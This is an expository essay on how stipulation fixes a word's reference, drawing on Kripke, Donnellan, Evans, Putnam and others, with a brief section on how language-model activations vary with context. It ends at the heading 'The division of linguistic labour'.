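# How stipulation fixes a word's reference, and whether reference can shift within a conversation

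## What reference is, and what it means for it to change

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, kind or property it stands for, which is called its referent. The referent of "Barack Obama" is a man, that of "Mount Kilimanjaro" is a mountain, and that of "gold" is a metal. People can set up this relation by stipulation, which means explicitly deciding what a word will mean or refer to, as when parents name a child. Later users usually keep the same referent, often for centuries and often while knowing very little about it, but sometimes the word comes to stand for something else. Philosophers of language have argued since the late nineteenth century about what ties a word to its referent. Their answers bear on whether one speaker, or two people in a single conversation, can change what an existing word refers to. A related question has come up in research on language models,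 the programs that generate text in systems such as ChatGPT, because the numbers a model computes for a word vary with the text before it.

### Reference, extension and meaning

The truth of a sentence depends on what its words refer to. "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, "John McCain was the 44th president of the United States" is false, and the two sentences differ only in the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) describes an account, going back to the German logician Gottlob Frege, on which an expression's reference is whatever it contributes to the truth or falsity of the sentences that contain it. A name contributes the thing named. A phrase such as "is a Democrat" contributes a function that gives "true" for a person who belongs to the Democratic Party and "false" for anyone else. Philosophers also call reference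 "extension", mostly when discussing general words, where it amounts to the set of things the word applies to. For example, the extension of "tiger" is the set of all tigers.

Meaning covers more than extension. The philosopher W. V. Quine used the word "cordate" for an animal with a heart and "renate" for an animal with kidneys. Suppose every animal with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa. The two words then have the same extension, but "All cordates are cordates" is trivial, while "All cordates are renates" states a zoological fact. A person could believe the first and have no opinion about the second. Philosophers call this further component of meaning "content", and Frege called it "sense".

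On the usual view, content determines reference. As long as the context and the facts stay the same, two expressions with the same content must have the same referent, though two expressions with the same referent can differ in content. If a word gains a new referent under those conditions, its content must therefore have changed too. But showing that a word's meaning has shifted in some respect is not enough to show that it refers to something new, because its content can change while its referent stays the same.

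We can ask what a word refers to, or what it is about a person or group that makes the word refer to that. The philosopher David Lewis separated these topics in 1970 and wrote that "only confusion comes of mixing" them. The first question belongs to semantics, and the second to what philosophers now call metasemantics. In the encyclopedia's comparison, an anthropologist might describe a community's table manners or ask how any set of rules comes to be a group's manners.

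Raatikainen's *Theories of Reference* argues that the main rival theories of reference have been answers to the metasemantic question. These theories did not always separate it from the semantic question. According to *Kripke*, a set of University of Washington teaching notes, the philosopher Saul Kripke criticised Frege for using "sense" both for a term's meaning and for the way its reference is determined. The distinction also matters when reference changes. A dictionary editor can record that a word has a new referent without knowing how it got one, but whether a single speaker could have caused the change by decision depends on the metasemantics.

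### Descriptivism

Until about 1970 most philosophers answered the metasemantic question with descriptivism, the view that a speaker associates a description with a name, and the name refers to the one thing that fits the description. For example, a speaker might associate "Socrates" with "the Greek philosopher who drank hemlock". Philosophers usually trace the view to Frege and Bertrand Russell, although Raatikainen notes some doubt about whether either held exactly this theory. Many descriptivists added that the description also gives the name's meaning. That would explain why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative. Both names refer to the planet Venus, but speakers associate one with a star seen in the evening and the other with a star seen in the morning. In 1958 John Searle loosened the theory by proposing that a name is tied to a cluster of descriptions and refers to whatever satisfies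 enough of them, so a speaker could be wrong about some.

Kripke and Keith Donnellan attacked both versions in the early 1970s. One of their arguments was that speakers can refer to someone without knowing a description that fits only that person. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of people, but when they ask "Who is Feynman?" they are asking about Feynman. Kripke proposed that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers that leads back to a first act of naming, which he called a baptism.

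The dispute affects how easily we should expect reference to change. For a classical descriptivist, each use of a name gets its referent from the description the speaker has in mind at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) points out that two uses of a name would then share a referent only by chance. Reference would shift easily, and the descriptivist would have to explain why names are as stable as they are. On Kripke's picture, reference is stable by default, and any change needs explaining.

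### Speaker's reference and semantic reference

A word's semantic reference is what it refers to in the language being spoken, while speaker's reference is what a speaker intends to talk about in using the word on a particular occasion. Kripke gave an example in a footnote to *Naming and Necessity* and developed it in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). Two men see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. Smith is the speaker's referent for both men, but the semantic referent of "Jones" has not changed and is still Jones.

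According to the University of Notre Dame's *Kripke on Donnellan*, Kripke defines the speaker's referent as the object that the speaker wishes to talk about and believes meets the conditions for being the semantic referent. The definition therefore doesn't cover a man who knows he is looking at Smith but calls him "Jones" as a joke. Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, argues that Kripke's purpose in distinguishing speaker's reference from semantic reference does not justify dividing reference into two kinds. The terminology is nonetheless common in the field.

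Ordinary questions about reference do not separate speaker's reference from semantic reference well. Heck's *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition* discusses an experiment that Edouard Machery and three colleagues published in 2004. Their subjects read about John, who has heard only that the logician Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In the story, a man named Schmidt found the proof and Gödel took the credit. Machery and his colleagues asked whom John is "talking about" when he uses the name "Gödel". Among Western subjects, 58% chose the man who took the credit, which is Kripke's answer, compared with 29% of East Asian subjects. The experimenters inferred that intuitions about reference differ between cultures.

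Heck's objection is that "talking about" can mean either kind of reference. To test this, Heck gave thirty-nine people a story about a girl, Grace, who wrongly believes that her neighbour Bob used to play professional baseball. Lily, whom Grace has never met, lives in the same apartments, Laughing Pines, and did play professionally. Heck asked whom Grace is talking about when she uses the phrase "the baseball player who lives at Laughing Pines". Thirty-eight people chose Bob, although the phrase fits only Lily. The sample is small, and the story uses a description while the original used a name, so the result does not establish how the 2004 subjects understood their question. But it does show that "Whom is she talking about?" is a poor test of what a word refers to.

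### What can look like a change of referent

Some words, such as "I", "here" and "now", pick out different things on different occasions because of what they mean. These words are called indexicals. If Anna and Ben each say "I like to ride my bicycle", Anna is talking about herself and Ben about himself, without any change in the English language. The philosopher David Kaplan explained indexicals by separating two kinds of meaning. A word's content is what it contributes to a statement in a given context, and its character is the rule that gives its content in any context. The character of "I" is roughly "return the speaker", which stays the same whoever speaks, while the content varies. What a description picks out can also change because the facts change. "The tallest man in the world" will pick out somebody new when a taller man grows up, even though its meaning stays the same.

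An ambiguous word has more than one meaning from the start. In Kripke's example, a burglar says that the cops are inside the bank, and "bank" could mean a financial institution or the side of a river. The burglar's intention determines which, and a listener who misunderstands him and then corrects himself has learned which meaning he intended. Names with several bearers raise the same problem. "Boris" may refer to a former British prime minister or a friend of the speaker. Kaplan counted these as two names that happen to sound alike, while François Recanati and others have proposed a single name that works somewhat like an indexical. On either account, the word doesn't acquire a new meaning when the listener finds out which Boris the speaker meant.

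Kripke distinguished such cases from one in which a burglar says "The cops are around the corner" to convey that it is time to leave. The words keep their ordinary meaning, and only what the speaker conveys with them is different. Kripke thought philosophers were too quick to find extra meanings in words, and he advised, "Do not posit an ambiguity unless you are really forced to". When a thesis meets a counterexample, its defender can too easily claim that some key term has a special sense there. The advice seems to apply equally to the claim that a word has changed its meaning halfway through a conversation.

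A speaker may also change what she thinks about something while still referring to it. Samantha Cameron might think of David Cameron as "my husband" and, after a divorce, as "my ex-husband", but she would be thinking of the same man. Similarly, a pupil may have heard only that Columbus was the first European in America, and then learn that Vikings arrived centuries earlier. She has corrected a belief about Columbus. Her word "Columbus" referred to him, not to an unknown Viking, both before and after the lesson.

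The name "Madagascar", an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, seems to have changed its referent. It apparently once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island through a confusion. Speakers today are not following a rule that picks out the mainland in one context and the island in another, and they have not formed new beliefs about the old region. A word can also gain a referent without losing the one it had. If someone names the hedgehog in her garden "Napoleon", she introduces a new use of the name, but people can still use it to refer to the French general.

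### Whose meaning changes

The hedgehog example also shows that a claim about a change of meaning must specify whose usage has changed. If the gardener tells nobody, only her own usage has changed. If she tells a guest, the two of them can discuss what Napoleon has done to the lawn, and they share the new use within their conversation. An eavesdropper would misunderstand them, because the name still refers to the general in the public language. The change in "Madagascar", by contrast, took place in the public language, and a single speaker who used the name for the mainland today would not change that language.

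Theories differ over whether the individual's reference or the community's comes first. Classical descriptivism starts with the individual. Frege and Russell both allowed that the description behind a name may differ between speakers, and Russell allowed that it may also change over time for the same speaker. P. F. Strawson started with the community, which on his version can use a name as long as the descriptions its experts associate with the name, taken together, are mostly true of one object. This helps explain how people who can't uniquely describe Feynman can still refer to him, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, speakers may then have no special access to what they are talking about. A speaker's sincere report that she meant something new by a word is good evidence of her intention. Whether it is also good evidence that the word's reference changed depends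 on whether the reference in question is hers, the conversation's or the community's.

### How a language model handles a word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that ordinarily stay fixed during a conversation. The weights include a table with a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. A token such as "bank" therefore enters the model with the same vector whether the text is about rivers or loans.

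From there the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Jurafsky, Martin and Inkpen (2025), in *Introduction to Transformers*, show the arrangement for the transformer, the design on which large language models rest: input tokens at the bottom, then an encoding of each token, then the stacked layers, and at the top a component that predicts the next token. Each layer computes a new vector for each position in the text. These computed numbers are the activations, and the pattern of activations for a stretch of text is the model's internal representation of it. Leaving aside how the model keeps track of word order, the scheme is

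h(i, 0) = E(wᵢ)

h(i, k) = Fₖ( h(1, k−1), …, h(i, k−1) )

where wᵢ is the token at position i, E is the table of input vectors, h(i, k) is the vector at position i after layer k, and Fₖ is the computation that layer k carries out. Training fixes E and every Fₖ. The vector h(i, k) can still differ from one text to the next, because the vectors at earlier positions go into it. The operation that brings them in is attention, which draws selectively on the other positions.

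The formula describes a causal model, which processes text from left to right. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, contrast this type with models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of a given word. A pair of sentences in lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) illustrates the difference. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken. If the last word is "wide" instead, "it" refers to the road. A causal model computes exactly the same activations at "it" in both sentences because the words up to that point are identical. BERT can produce different activations there because it also uses the last word.

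The slides introduce the example with the remark that a word's meaning changes in context and that a good representation should change with it. This uses "meaning" more loosely than Kaplan does. The pronoun refers to a chicken in one sentence and a road in the other, but its meaning in English is the same in both. Activations might likewise differ because the model has resolved an ambiguous word, because the earlier text supplied new information about the same thing, or because of something unrelated to meaning, such as the tone of the passage. Experimenters have found that a model's internal representation of a word can change greatly within one context. When it does, does the word now refer to something else as the model uses it?

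## How a stipulation gives a word its referent

Kripke set out his account of naming in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the text of three lectures he gave in 1970. On this account, a name begins with a baptism, the first act of naming, and later speakers take the name from it. The baptiser may point at the thing, as an astronomer might point to a star and name it "Alpha Centauri". Or she may describe it, as the London police did if they decided to use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed a certain series of murders.

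According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the standard case the person giving the name can perceive the thing she is naming. Kripke suggested that pointing might itself count as a kind of description ("the star right over there"), but left this open. Descriptions also let us name things nobody has seen, and they can fix the reference of terms we would not ordinarily call names, such as "one metre" and "100 degrees centigrade".

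Descriptions play a much smaller role here than in descriptivism. Only the baptiser might need one, and people who get the name from her can forget the description or never learn it.

### Fixing a referent without giving a meaning

Someone who defines a word by a description may intend the word as a synonym for the description, as "bachelor" is short for "unmarried man". Or she may use the description only to indicate which thing the word will stand for, which Kripke called fixing the reference.

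Whether a description gives a name's meaning or only fixes its reference matters when we talk about how things might have gone. Suppose we introduce "Aristotle" with the description "the greatest man who studied with Plato". If the name is a synonym for the description, then when we describe a situation where Aristotle never met Plato, "Aristotle" stands for some other pupil. If the description only fixes the reference, the name still stands for the same man, and we can ask what he would have done without Plato.

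Kripke called a term of this kind a rigid designator, meaning that it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. By his test, "the US president in 1970" is not rigid, because someone other than Nixon, such as Hubert Humphrey, could have won the election and been president then. "Nixon" is rigid, because nobody other than Nixon could have been Nixon.

We can put the contrast in symbols. Let d(w) be whatever fits the description in a possible situation w, and let @ be the actual situation. A name N that someone introduces with the description then has one of these patterns:

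N(w) = d(w), if N is a synonym of the description

N(w) = d(@), if the description only fixes the reference of N

The right-hand side of the lower line does not contain w, so the referent cannot vary from one situation to another. The baptiser uses the description once, to pick out a thing in the actual world. After that, the name stands for that thing, whatever we imagine happening to it.

Kaplan invented an operator, "dthat", which does the same to any description. In *Superficially and Deeply Contingent A Priori Truths*, Ruffino (2016) gives the example "dthat [the German chancellor in 2016]". This refers to Angela Merkel even when we discuss a situation in which she lost the previous election. Without the operator, the description would refer to whoever had won.

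Rigidity is a feature of our words as we use them. Nixon's parents might have given him a different name, and people would then have called him by it, but we describe that situation in our own language. Similarly, people might have used the sentence "two plus two equals four" to mean that seven is even, but two plus two would still have equaled four.

Michael Dummett doubted that such examples establish rigidity. "Neptune might not have disturbed the orbit of Uranus" seems true, and Kripke inferred that "Neptune" is not short for "the planet that disturbed the orbit of Uranus". Dummett replied that a name could be short for a description that we always use to pick out the object before asking what might have happened. The sentence would then mean that the planet that disturbed the orbit of Uranus is such that it might not have done so, which is true. As Ruffino reports, Donnellan concluded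 that nothing in ordinary usage can show whether a name like "Neptune" is rigid, and that only the intention of the person who introduced it could settle this. This is a problem for the claim that ordinary names in general are rigid, but less of a problem for stipulated names, because the person making the stipulation can say that she intends the name rigidly.

### The standard metre and Neptune

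Suppose someone stipulates that one metre is the length, at time t₀, of a certain stick S kept in Paris. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that we can say neither that the standard metre is one metre long nor that it is not. Kripke thought he must be wrong. If we can measure the stick and find that it is 39.37 inches long, it is hard to see why it isn't one metre long.

Suppose someone had heated S just before t₀, and it had expanded by a millimetre. "The length of S at t₀" would then have picked out a slightly greater length, but "one metre", as we use the phrase, would still refer to the length S actually had. S would therefore have been 1.001 metres long at t₀, not one metre. People in that situation might have held the same ceremony and used "one metre" for the longer length, but their phrase would then have referred to a different length from ours.

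The name "Neptune" works in the same way. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Leverrier concluded that an unknown planet was causing irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Kripke supposes that Leverrier named the planet before anyone had seen it, using the description "the planet that causes these perturbations". If a collision had knocked Neptune off its course a million years earlier, and some other body had disturbed Uranus instead, the description would have picked out that other body. "Neptune" would still refer to the planet it refers to now, and it would be true to say that Neptune had no effect on Uranus. Leverrier could have accepted all this on the day he introduced the name.

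### What the stipulator knows

Philosophers call a truth a priori if someone can know it without evidence from experience. They call it necessary if it could not have been false, and contingent if it could have been. Before Kripke, few philosophers separated the a priori from the necessary. He argued that stipulations produce truths that are a priori but contingent. The person who defined the metre does not have to measure S to know that it is one metre long, although S might have had another length.

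Salmon (2020), in *Naming and Non-necessity*, reconstructs the reasoning as a proof, using the invented name "OneMeter" for the length of S at t₀. In a shortened form it runs:

1. By stipulation, if S exists at t₀, "OneMeter" refers to the length of S at t₀.
2. So the sentence "If S exists at t₀, the length of S at t₀ is OneMeter" is true.
3. That sentence is true if and only if, if S exists at t₀, the length of S at t₀ is OneMeter.
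4. Therefore, if S exists at t₀, the length of S at t₀ is OneMeter.

Nobody has measured anything to reach this conclusion, yet it is contingent because heat would have changed the stick's length. The "if" is needed because no stipulation can guarantee that there is a stick. In the same way, Leverrier could know that if exactly one planet was disturbing Uranus, then Neptune was disturbing Uranus. He needed years of other people's observations to conclude that there was such a planet but, as Ruffino points out, he could know the conditional without them.

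Kripke had doubts about his own example. In a footnote, he asked whether someone who merely sets up a system of measurement has learned a new fact about the world, and he thought it plausible that in some sense they have not. He left the question unresolved but still called such truths a priori.

In 1977, Donnellan turned this doubt into an objection by distinguishing knowing that a sentence is true from knowing the truth it expresses. For example, a person who speaks no Mandarin might learn from a reliable friend that a Mandarin sentence is true without knowing what it means. Donnellan thought that Leverrier knew only that his sentence about Neptune was true. He would accept step 2 of the proof but deny that the stipulator can reach step 4 without evidence from experience.

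Ruffino (2021), in *Fixação de referência descritiva e privilégios epistêmicos*, quotes two of Donnellan's examples. In the first, Donnellan borrows Kaplan's name "Newman 1" and gives it to the first child born in the twenty-first century, about twenty-five years in advance. The child is born just after midnight and his parents call him John. Donnellan thought it would be "outrageous" to tell John that we had known, decades before his birth, that he would be the first child of the century. In the second, the inhabitants of Neptune call their planet "Enutpen" and watch through a videoscope as Leverrier makes his stipulation. They would not conclude that he now knows that Enutpen is disturbing Uranus. Donnellan held that if Leverrier did know this about the planet, people with another name for it should be able to use that name to report his knowledge.

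Robin Jeshion replied in 2001 that Donnellan's principle has exceptions, as Donnellan had admitted. The Babylonians would have said that Hesperus was the first body to appear in the evening sky, but would not have said this of Phosphorus. We can still truly say that they knew it of Phosphorus, since the two are one planet. Jeshion explained such cases by the different ways, or guises, in which people think of a single object. She argued that a stipulation always creates such a difference, because the stipulator thinks of the object as whatever fits the description and everyone else thinks of it in some other way. If she is right, the Neptunians' reluctance does not show that Leverrier lacked knowledge of their planet.

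Ruffino objects that Kripke's claim was about what the stipulator can know from her own perspective, so other people's perspectives do not seem relevant. Jeshion's reply weakens Donnellan's examples as evidence, but a defender of Kripke must still show that the stipulator has this knowledge. Jeshion also defends the more general view that we can think about a particular thing without ever having had contact with it. On her view, a name we introduce by description can give us beliefs about the thing itself, not merely the belief that something fits the description.

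If names introduced by description also gave us knowledge, it would be suspiciously easy to get. *Semantic Stipulation and Knowledge De Re* sets out the principles that lead to this result. One is that introducing a name by description enables a speaker to believe the corresponding claim about the object, and another is that if she can believe the claim, she can also know it. For example, Kaplan and Robert Sleigh used "Shorty" as a name for the world's shortest spy. On these principles, anyone could come to know of a particular secret agent that he is the shortest spy in the world by introducing the name, although this knowledge would not be enough for an intelligence officer to arrest anyone.

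Salmon locates the mistake in step 3 of the proof. He thinks that knowing this step, which looks trivial, requires knowing something about a particular length. He imagines someone who has heard of S but never seen it, and who defines the metre as its length while supposing that S is about an inch long. She knows that the sentence in step 2 is true, but she does not know, of the length 39.37 inches, that S has that length. Someone who was looking at S when she defined the metre would know this, but she would know it from looking.

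In unpublished lectures from 1986, Kripke tried a more cautious example. Roughly, the stipulator claims that if she is having a visual experience of a stick about a yard long, and is under no illusion, then the stick in front of her is one metre long. Because the claim is now conditional on the experience, the experience should no longer count as evidence for it. Salmon replies by imagining the stipulator blindfolded. She may know the right length from a different stick, but her only good reason to believe the claim about that length is that she isn't having any such visual experience. In his view, that reason still depends on experience.

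The argument about Leverrier depends on direct reference, the view that a name such as "Neptune" contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses. Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, considers this view implausible and argues that other philosophers have wrongly attributed it to Kripke. A term can be rigid, meaning that it refers to the same thing in every possible situation, without being directly referential. For example, "the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter" is a description, but it refers to the same number in every possible situation.

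Gareth Evans accepted that stipulated names are rigid but thought they keep a descriptive content. His example, quoted in Chrisley's *Singular Terms and Reference*, was "Let us call whoever invented the zip 'Julius'", and he called such words descriptive names. According to Ruffino, Evans held that "Julius is British" and "The inventor of the zip is British" have the same content, although they work differently in claims about what might have been. Julius might not have invented the zip, because he might have taken up other work, but it could not have been that the inventor of the zip, whoever that was, did not invent it.

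Evans therefore distinguished two kinds of contingency. "If anyone invented the zip, Julius did" is superficially contingent, because somebody else might have invented it instead, but Evans called it deeply necessary. Chalmers, in *On the Deeply Contingent A Priori*, explains this by distinguishing two ways of considering a possible situation. We can treat it as counterfactual, keeping the actual referent of "Julius" and asking what that person would have done. Or we can suppose that it is actual and ask whom "Julius" then refers to. If it turns out that a woman in Chicago invented the zip, then Julius is that woman. However the facts turn out, Julius will be the inventor if there is one. In the formula N(w) = d(@), the first approach varies only w, while the second also varies @.

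On this account, the stipulator's knowledge is not very surprising, because it does not rule out any way the world could turn out to be. The account only works for names that keep their descriptive content, which Evans thought were rare. It seems to suit "Julius" better than "Neptune", because astronomers have long been able to find Neptune with a telescope and no longer depend on its effect on Uranus's orbit.

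The dispute is about knowledge and thought, and it gives little reason to doubt that the stipulation succeeded. Donnellan could agree that "Neptune" had a referent before anyone saw the planet, since he could hardly have called Leverrier's sentence true otherwise. We can therefore give a word a referent while knowing almost nothing about the thing we name.

### How a stipulation can fail

Leverrier also postulated a planet called "Vulcan" to explain irregularities in the orbit of Mercury, but there is no such planet. He was as skilled and sincere as when he introduced "Neptune", and he used the same kind of description, but a word introduced this way has a referent only if something fits the description. Donnellan called a stipulation that fails in this way "an unhappy one" and held that it does not take effect. Salmon words the stipulation so that "Neptune" names the planet disturbing Uranus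 if exactly one planet is doing so, and otherwise names nothing.

"Vulcan" has no referent, and philosophers disagree about what meaning, if any, such a word has. If a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence's meaning, "Vulcan is hot" does not seem to express a complete claim. On Evans's theory, a descriptive name can be understood even without a bearer, because its content comes from the description.

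The words "exactly one" in Salmon's version rule out a different failure. If two planets had been disturbing Uranus, nothing in Leverrier's description would have made "Neptune" the name of one rather than the other. A name stipulated to refer to the inventor of the zip would fail in the same way if a committee had invented it. The description must fit only one thing, whether or not the baptiser can tell which thing it is. She can allow for some error, as Kripke's police did by naming the man who committed all the murders "or most of them". The name would then still refer to him if somebody else turned out to have committed one of the murders. But a description that is too loose may fit several people.

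A description must also pick out the thing without relying on the name itself. Kripke's example of a useless stipulation was "By 'Cicero' I shall refer to the man I call 'Cicero'". The circularity can be less obvious, as when someone identifies Einstein as the discoverer of relativity theory but can identify relativity theory only as Einstein's theory.

A name can acquire a referent even when the description used to introduce it is false of that referent. Suppose someone introduced the name "Phosphorus" with the description "the morning star". The name refers to Venus, which is a planet and not a star. *Naming and Necessity* says that a more cautious description, if there is one, really fixes the reference, in this case perhaps "the heavenly body visible over there in the morning". That person could see Venus but was wrong about what it was. Leverrier had not seen anything that he was naming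 "Vulcan", so when his description failed, he had nothing else to attach the name to.

Sight and pointing do not fully settle what a word refers to either. Suppose a woman points at a cat and says, "That is to be called 'Tom'". She is also pointing at the cat's head, its fur and its colour. Wittgenstein noticed that if we point at two nuts to teach somebody the word "two", he may take it as a name for that group of nuts. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discussed this as the qua problem in *Language and Reality* (1987). "Qua" is Latin for "as", and the problem is to explain why the woman counts as naming what is in front of her as an animal and not as a patch of fur. The metre case avoids the problem only because the stipulation mentions length. The stick also has a weight and a colour, and someone who just held it up and said "This is one metre" would not have made clear which property she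 was naming.

The problem is harder for words that stand for kinds. Someone who points at a tiger to introduce a word for its kind is also pointing at a mammal, a predator and a striped animal. Pointing at more tigers doesn't help, because they are all mammals too. She could point at a lion and say "not that", which would rule out "mammal" and "predator" but not "striped animal".

Devitt and Sterelny's solution was to require the baptiser to have some general category in mind, such as "animal" or "material object". This makes even a baptism by pointing depend partly on a description. It does not fully restore descriptivism, since people who learn the name later need not associate the category with it. But it is hard to say how specific the category should be. If the person who named Phosphorus had to be right that it was a star, the name would have no referent. If a baptiser needed only to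 have "thing" in mind, nothing would determine whether she had named a cat or its fur. When naming a kind, the baptiser can intend her word to stand for whatever species the animal in front of her belongs to, without knowing what makes something a member of that species. Her intention limits the referent to a species, and facts about the animal determine which one.

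## How reference is passed on and held fixed by the community and the world

Most people who use a name were not there when someone gave it to its bearer. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke describes how the name reaches them through a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, the friends mention him to others, and the name spreads. Someone who overheard Feynman's name in a market can refer to Feynman, even if she has forgotten where she heard it and could not tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. She can do so because the chain of speakers that ends with her goes back to Feynman.

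### The chain of communication

Strawson had already suggested, in a footnote, that one speaker's reference can depend on another's. In his version the speaker needs a description, such as "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'", so she must know where she got the name. Kripke's chain fixes the reference whether or not she knows this. Suppose she learned "Cicero" from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator, but now thinks she learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. In Strawson's version, she refers to the spy. Kripke thinks she refers to the orator, because the reference depends on how the name actually reached her.

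Kripke requires a speaker who learns a name to intend, when she learns it, to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark has no such intention. A causal chain still connects his use of the name to the French emperor, but that chain does not preserve reference, and people who learn the name from him will be referring to the aardvark.

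In *The links of causal chains*, Kamp (2022) describes each link in a causal chain as a transfer of "command" of the name. A speaker can transfer it without meaning to teach anyone anything. If she says that Feynman is giving a lecture on Tuesday, her listener learns about the lecture and how to use the name. The people who can use a name are those who took part in the baptism, if they are still alive, and everyone connected to them by a chain of transfers. This group changes constantly, but each transfer in principle preserves the referent.

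### Why false beliefs do not break the chain

In his best-known example, Kripke imagines that Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and Gödel took the credit. Many people have heard nothing about Gödel except that he proved this theorem. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's description, these people would refer to Schmidt when they said "Gödel". Kripke thought it clear that they would be referring to Gödel, and saying something false about him when they said he proved the theorem.

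Kripke also gave a real example. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first and that Peano credited him in a footnote. "Peano discovered the axioms" therefore seems to be a common mistake about Peano, whereas on the descriptivist's account it would be a trivial truth about Dedekind. A name can refer to someone even if the speaker's beliefs fit nobody. If the proof had appeared on Gödel's desk through a random scattering of atoms, nobody would have proved the theorem, but "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel.

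A descriptivist might use a more careful description, such as "the man who most people think proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Kripke objected that if most people learned that Dedekind discovered the axioms credited to Peano, a speaker who had missed the news would start referring to Dedekind when using the name "Peano". He also objected that the description is circular if everyone relies on it. People can think that Gödel proved the theorem only if they can already think about Gödel, so their opinion cannot be what first connects the name to him.

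Someone can still decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem. Kripke accepted that she would then refer to Schmidt if Schmidt had proved it, and denied only that ordinary speakers use the name this way.

### A picture rather than a theory

Kripke said he was offering a "better picture" than the descriptivist's, not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for reference. He knew that a causal chain from a name back to a person is not enough to make the name refer to that person. A chain may lead from the name "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably aren't referring to the saint. In another example, a teacher tells a class that George Smith squared the circle. He made this up and used his neighbour's name because it was the first he thought of. Kripke doubted that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour.

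The account also relies on the notion of intending to use a word with the same reference as someone else, so it does not explain reference in other terms. Kripke suspected that no such explanation would succeed. He firmly held that speakers usually depend on other people for their reference and that their false beliefs don't change what they refer to, but he said much less about what breaks a chain.

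### The survey about Gödel

Kripke expected his readers to agree with him about Gödel. In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) tested whether people in general do. They gave stories in English to 31 Western undergraduates at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese undergraduates at the University of Hong Kong. Psychologists had found that Westerners rely more on causes when they classify things and East Asians more on similarity, so the experimenters predicted that Westerners would give more answers that fit a causal account. As mentioned earlier, the Western participants gave Kripke's answer about twice as often as the Chinese participants.

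Each student read two stories like the one about Gödel and two in which the description associated with a name fits nobody. On the Gödel stories, the Western students averaged 1.13 Kripkean answers out of 2, and the Chinese students 0.63. On the other two stories, the Western students averaged 1.23 and the Chinese students 1.32, which is not a significant difference, although the experimenters had predicted one. Students also disagreed within each group, and about two-fifths of the Western students chose Schmidt.

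The main reply, which Heck tested, is that the survey question may have been about speaker's reference, while Kripke's claim concerns semantic reference. Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson (2012, *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*) accept this reply and suggest a better test from one of Kripke's footnotes. Suppose a woman believes that Aristotle wrote the *Republic*, knows nothing else about him, and says that Aristotle commits a fallacy in one passage. She then learns that Plato wrote the book. If she had been using "Aristotle" for the author, whoever he was, she could insist that her statement was true. If the name referred to Aristotle all along, she should take the statement back. The survey had no question about whether John should take anything back.

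Ichikawa and his co-authors also think that Kripke's account depends little on the example. Kripke had already argued from names like "Feynman", for which many speakers have no identifying description. If the students who chose Schmidt were right, descriptions would fix the reference of more names than Kripke thought, as one did for "Neptune", but the rest of his account would be unaffected.

In reply, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2013), in *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, say that they were criticising the practice of choosing a theory of reference by asking what seems right in imagined cases, and never Kripke's case against descriptivism. This has some force because Kripke left much of the theory unfinished, and philosophers who try to complete it usually rely on such cases. The survey's question was ambiguous, so the survey is weak evidence that "Gödel" refers to different people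 in New Jersey and Hong Kong. It is a better reason not to assume that everyone shares a philosopher's reaction to an example.

### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam extended the argument from names to general words in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He attacked two assumptions that philosophers had usually held together: that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that the meaning determines the extension. By a psychological state he meant one that requires the existence of nothing besides the person, which I will call an internal state. Jealousy, in the ordinary sense, is not an internal state, because a man cannot be jealous of his neighbour unless the neighbour exists.

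If both assumptions are true, two people in the same internal state must use a word with the same extension. Putnam's counterexample is a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes and rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water", but it is a different substance whose long chemical formula he shortens to XYZ. In 1750, about fifty years before chemists on either planet would have discovered the difference, an Earthling named Oscar could have had a counterpart on Twin Earth with exactly the same thoughts, feelings and experiences. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" still applied to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ.

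It may seem that "water" in 1750 applied to anything that looked and behaved like water. Putnam's answer depends on how people explain such words. Someone points at a glass and says "This liquid is called water", and in doing so assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what the people around her call "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, she will not want anyone to accept her explanation. If the assumption is correct, the rule is

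x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass

Speakers can use this rule without knowing what makes two samples the same liquid, which may take a great deal of research to discover. A traveller in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have wrongly believed it was the same liquid as that in Lake Michigan. When chemists later corrected such mistakes, they changed what people believed about water, but not the extension of "water".

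This assumes that speakers in 1750 already meant sameness of underlying substance by "water". An opponent could reply that those speakers had never settled whether the word applied to something like XYZ, and that chemists settled it later. The example is also flawed because a human body is mostly water, so Oscar could not have an exact physical copy on a planet without water. Putnam's other examples avoid both problems.

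### The division of linguistic labour

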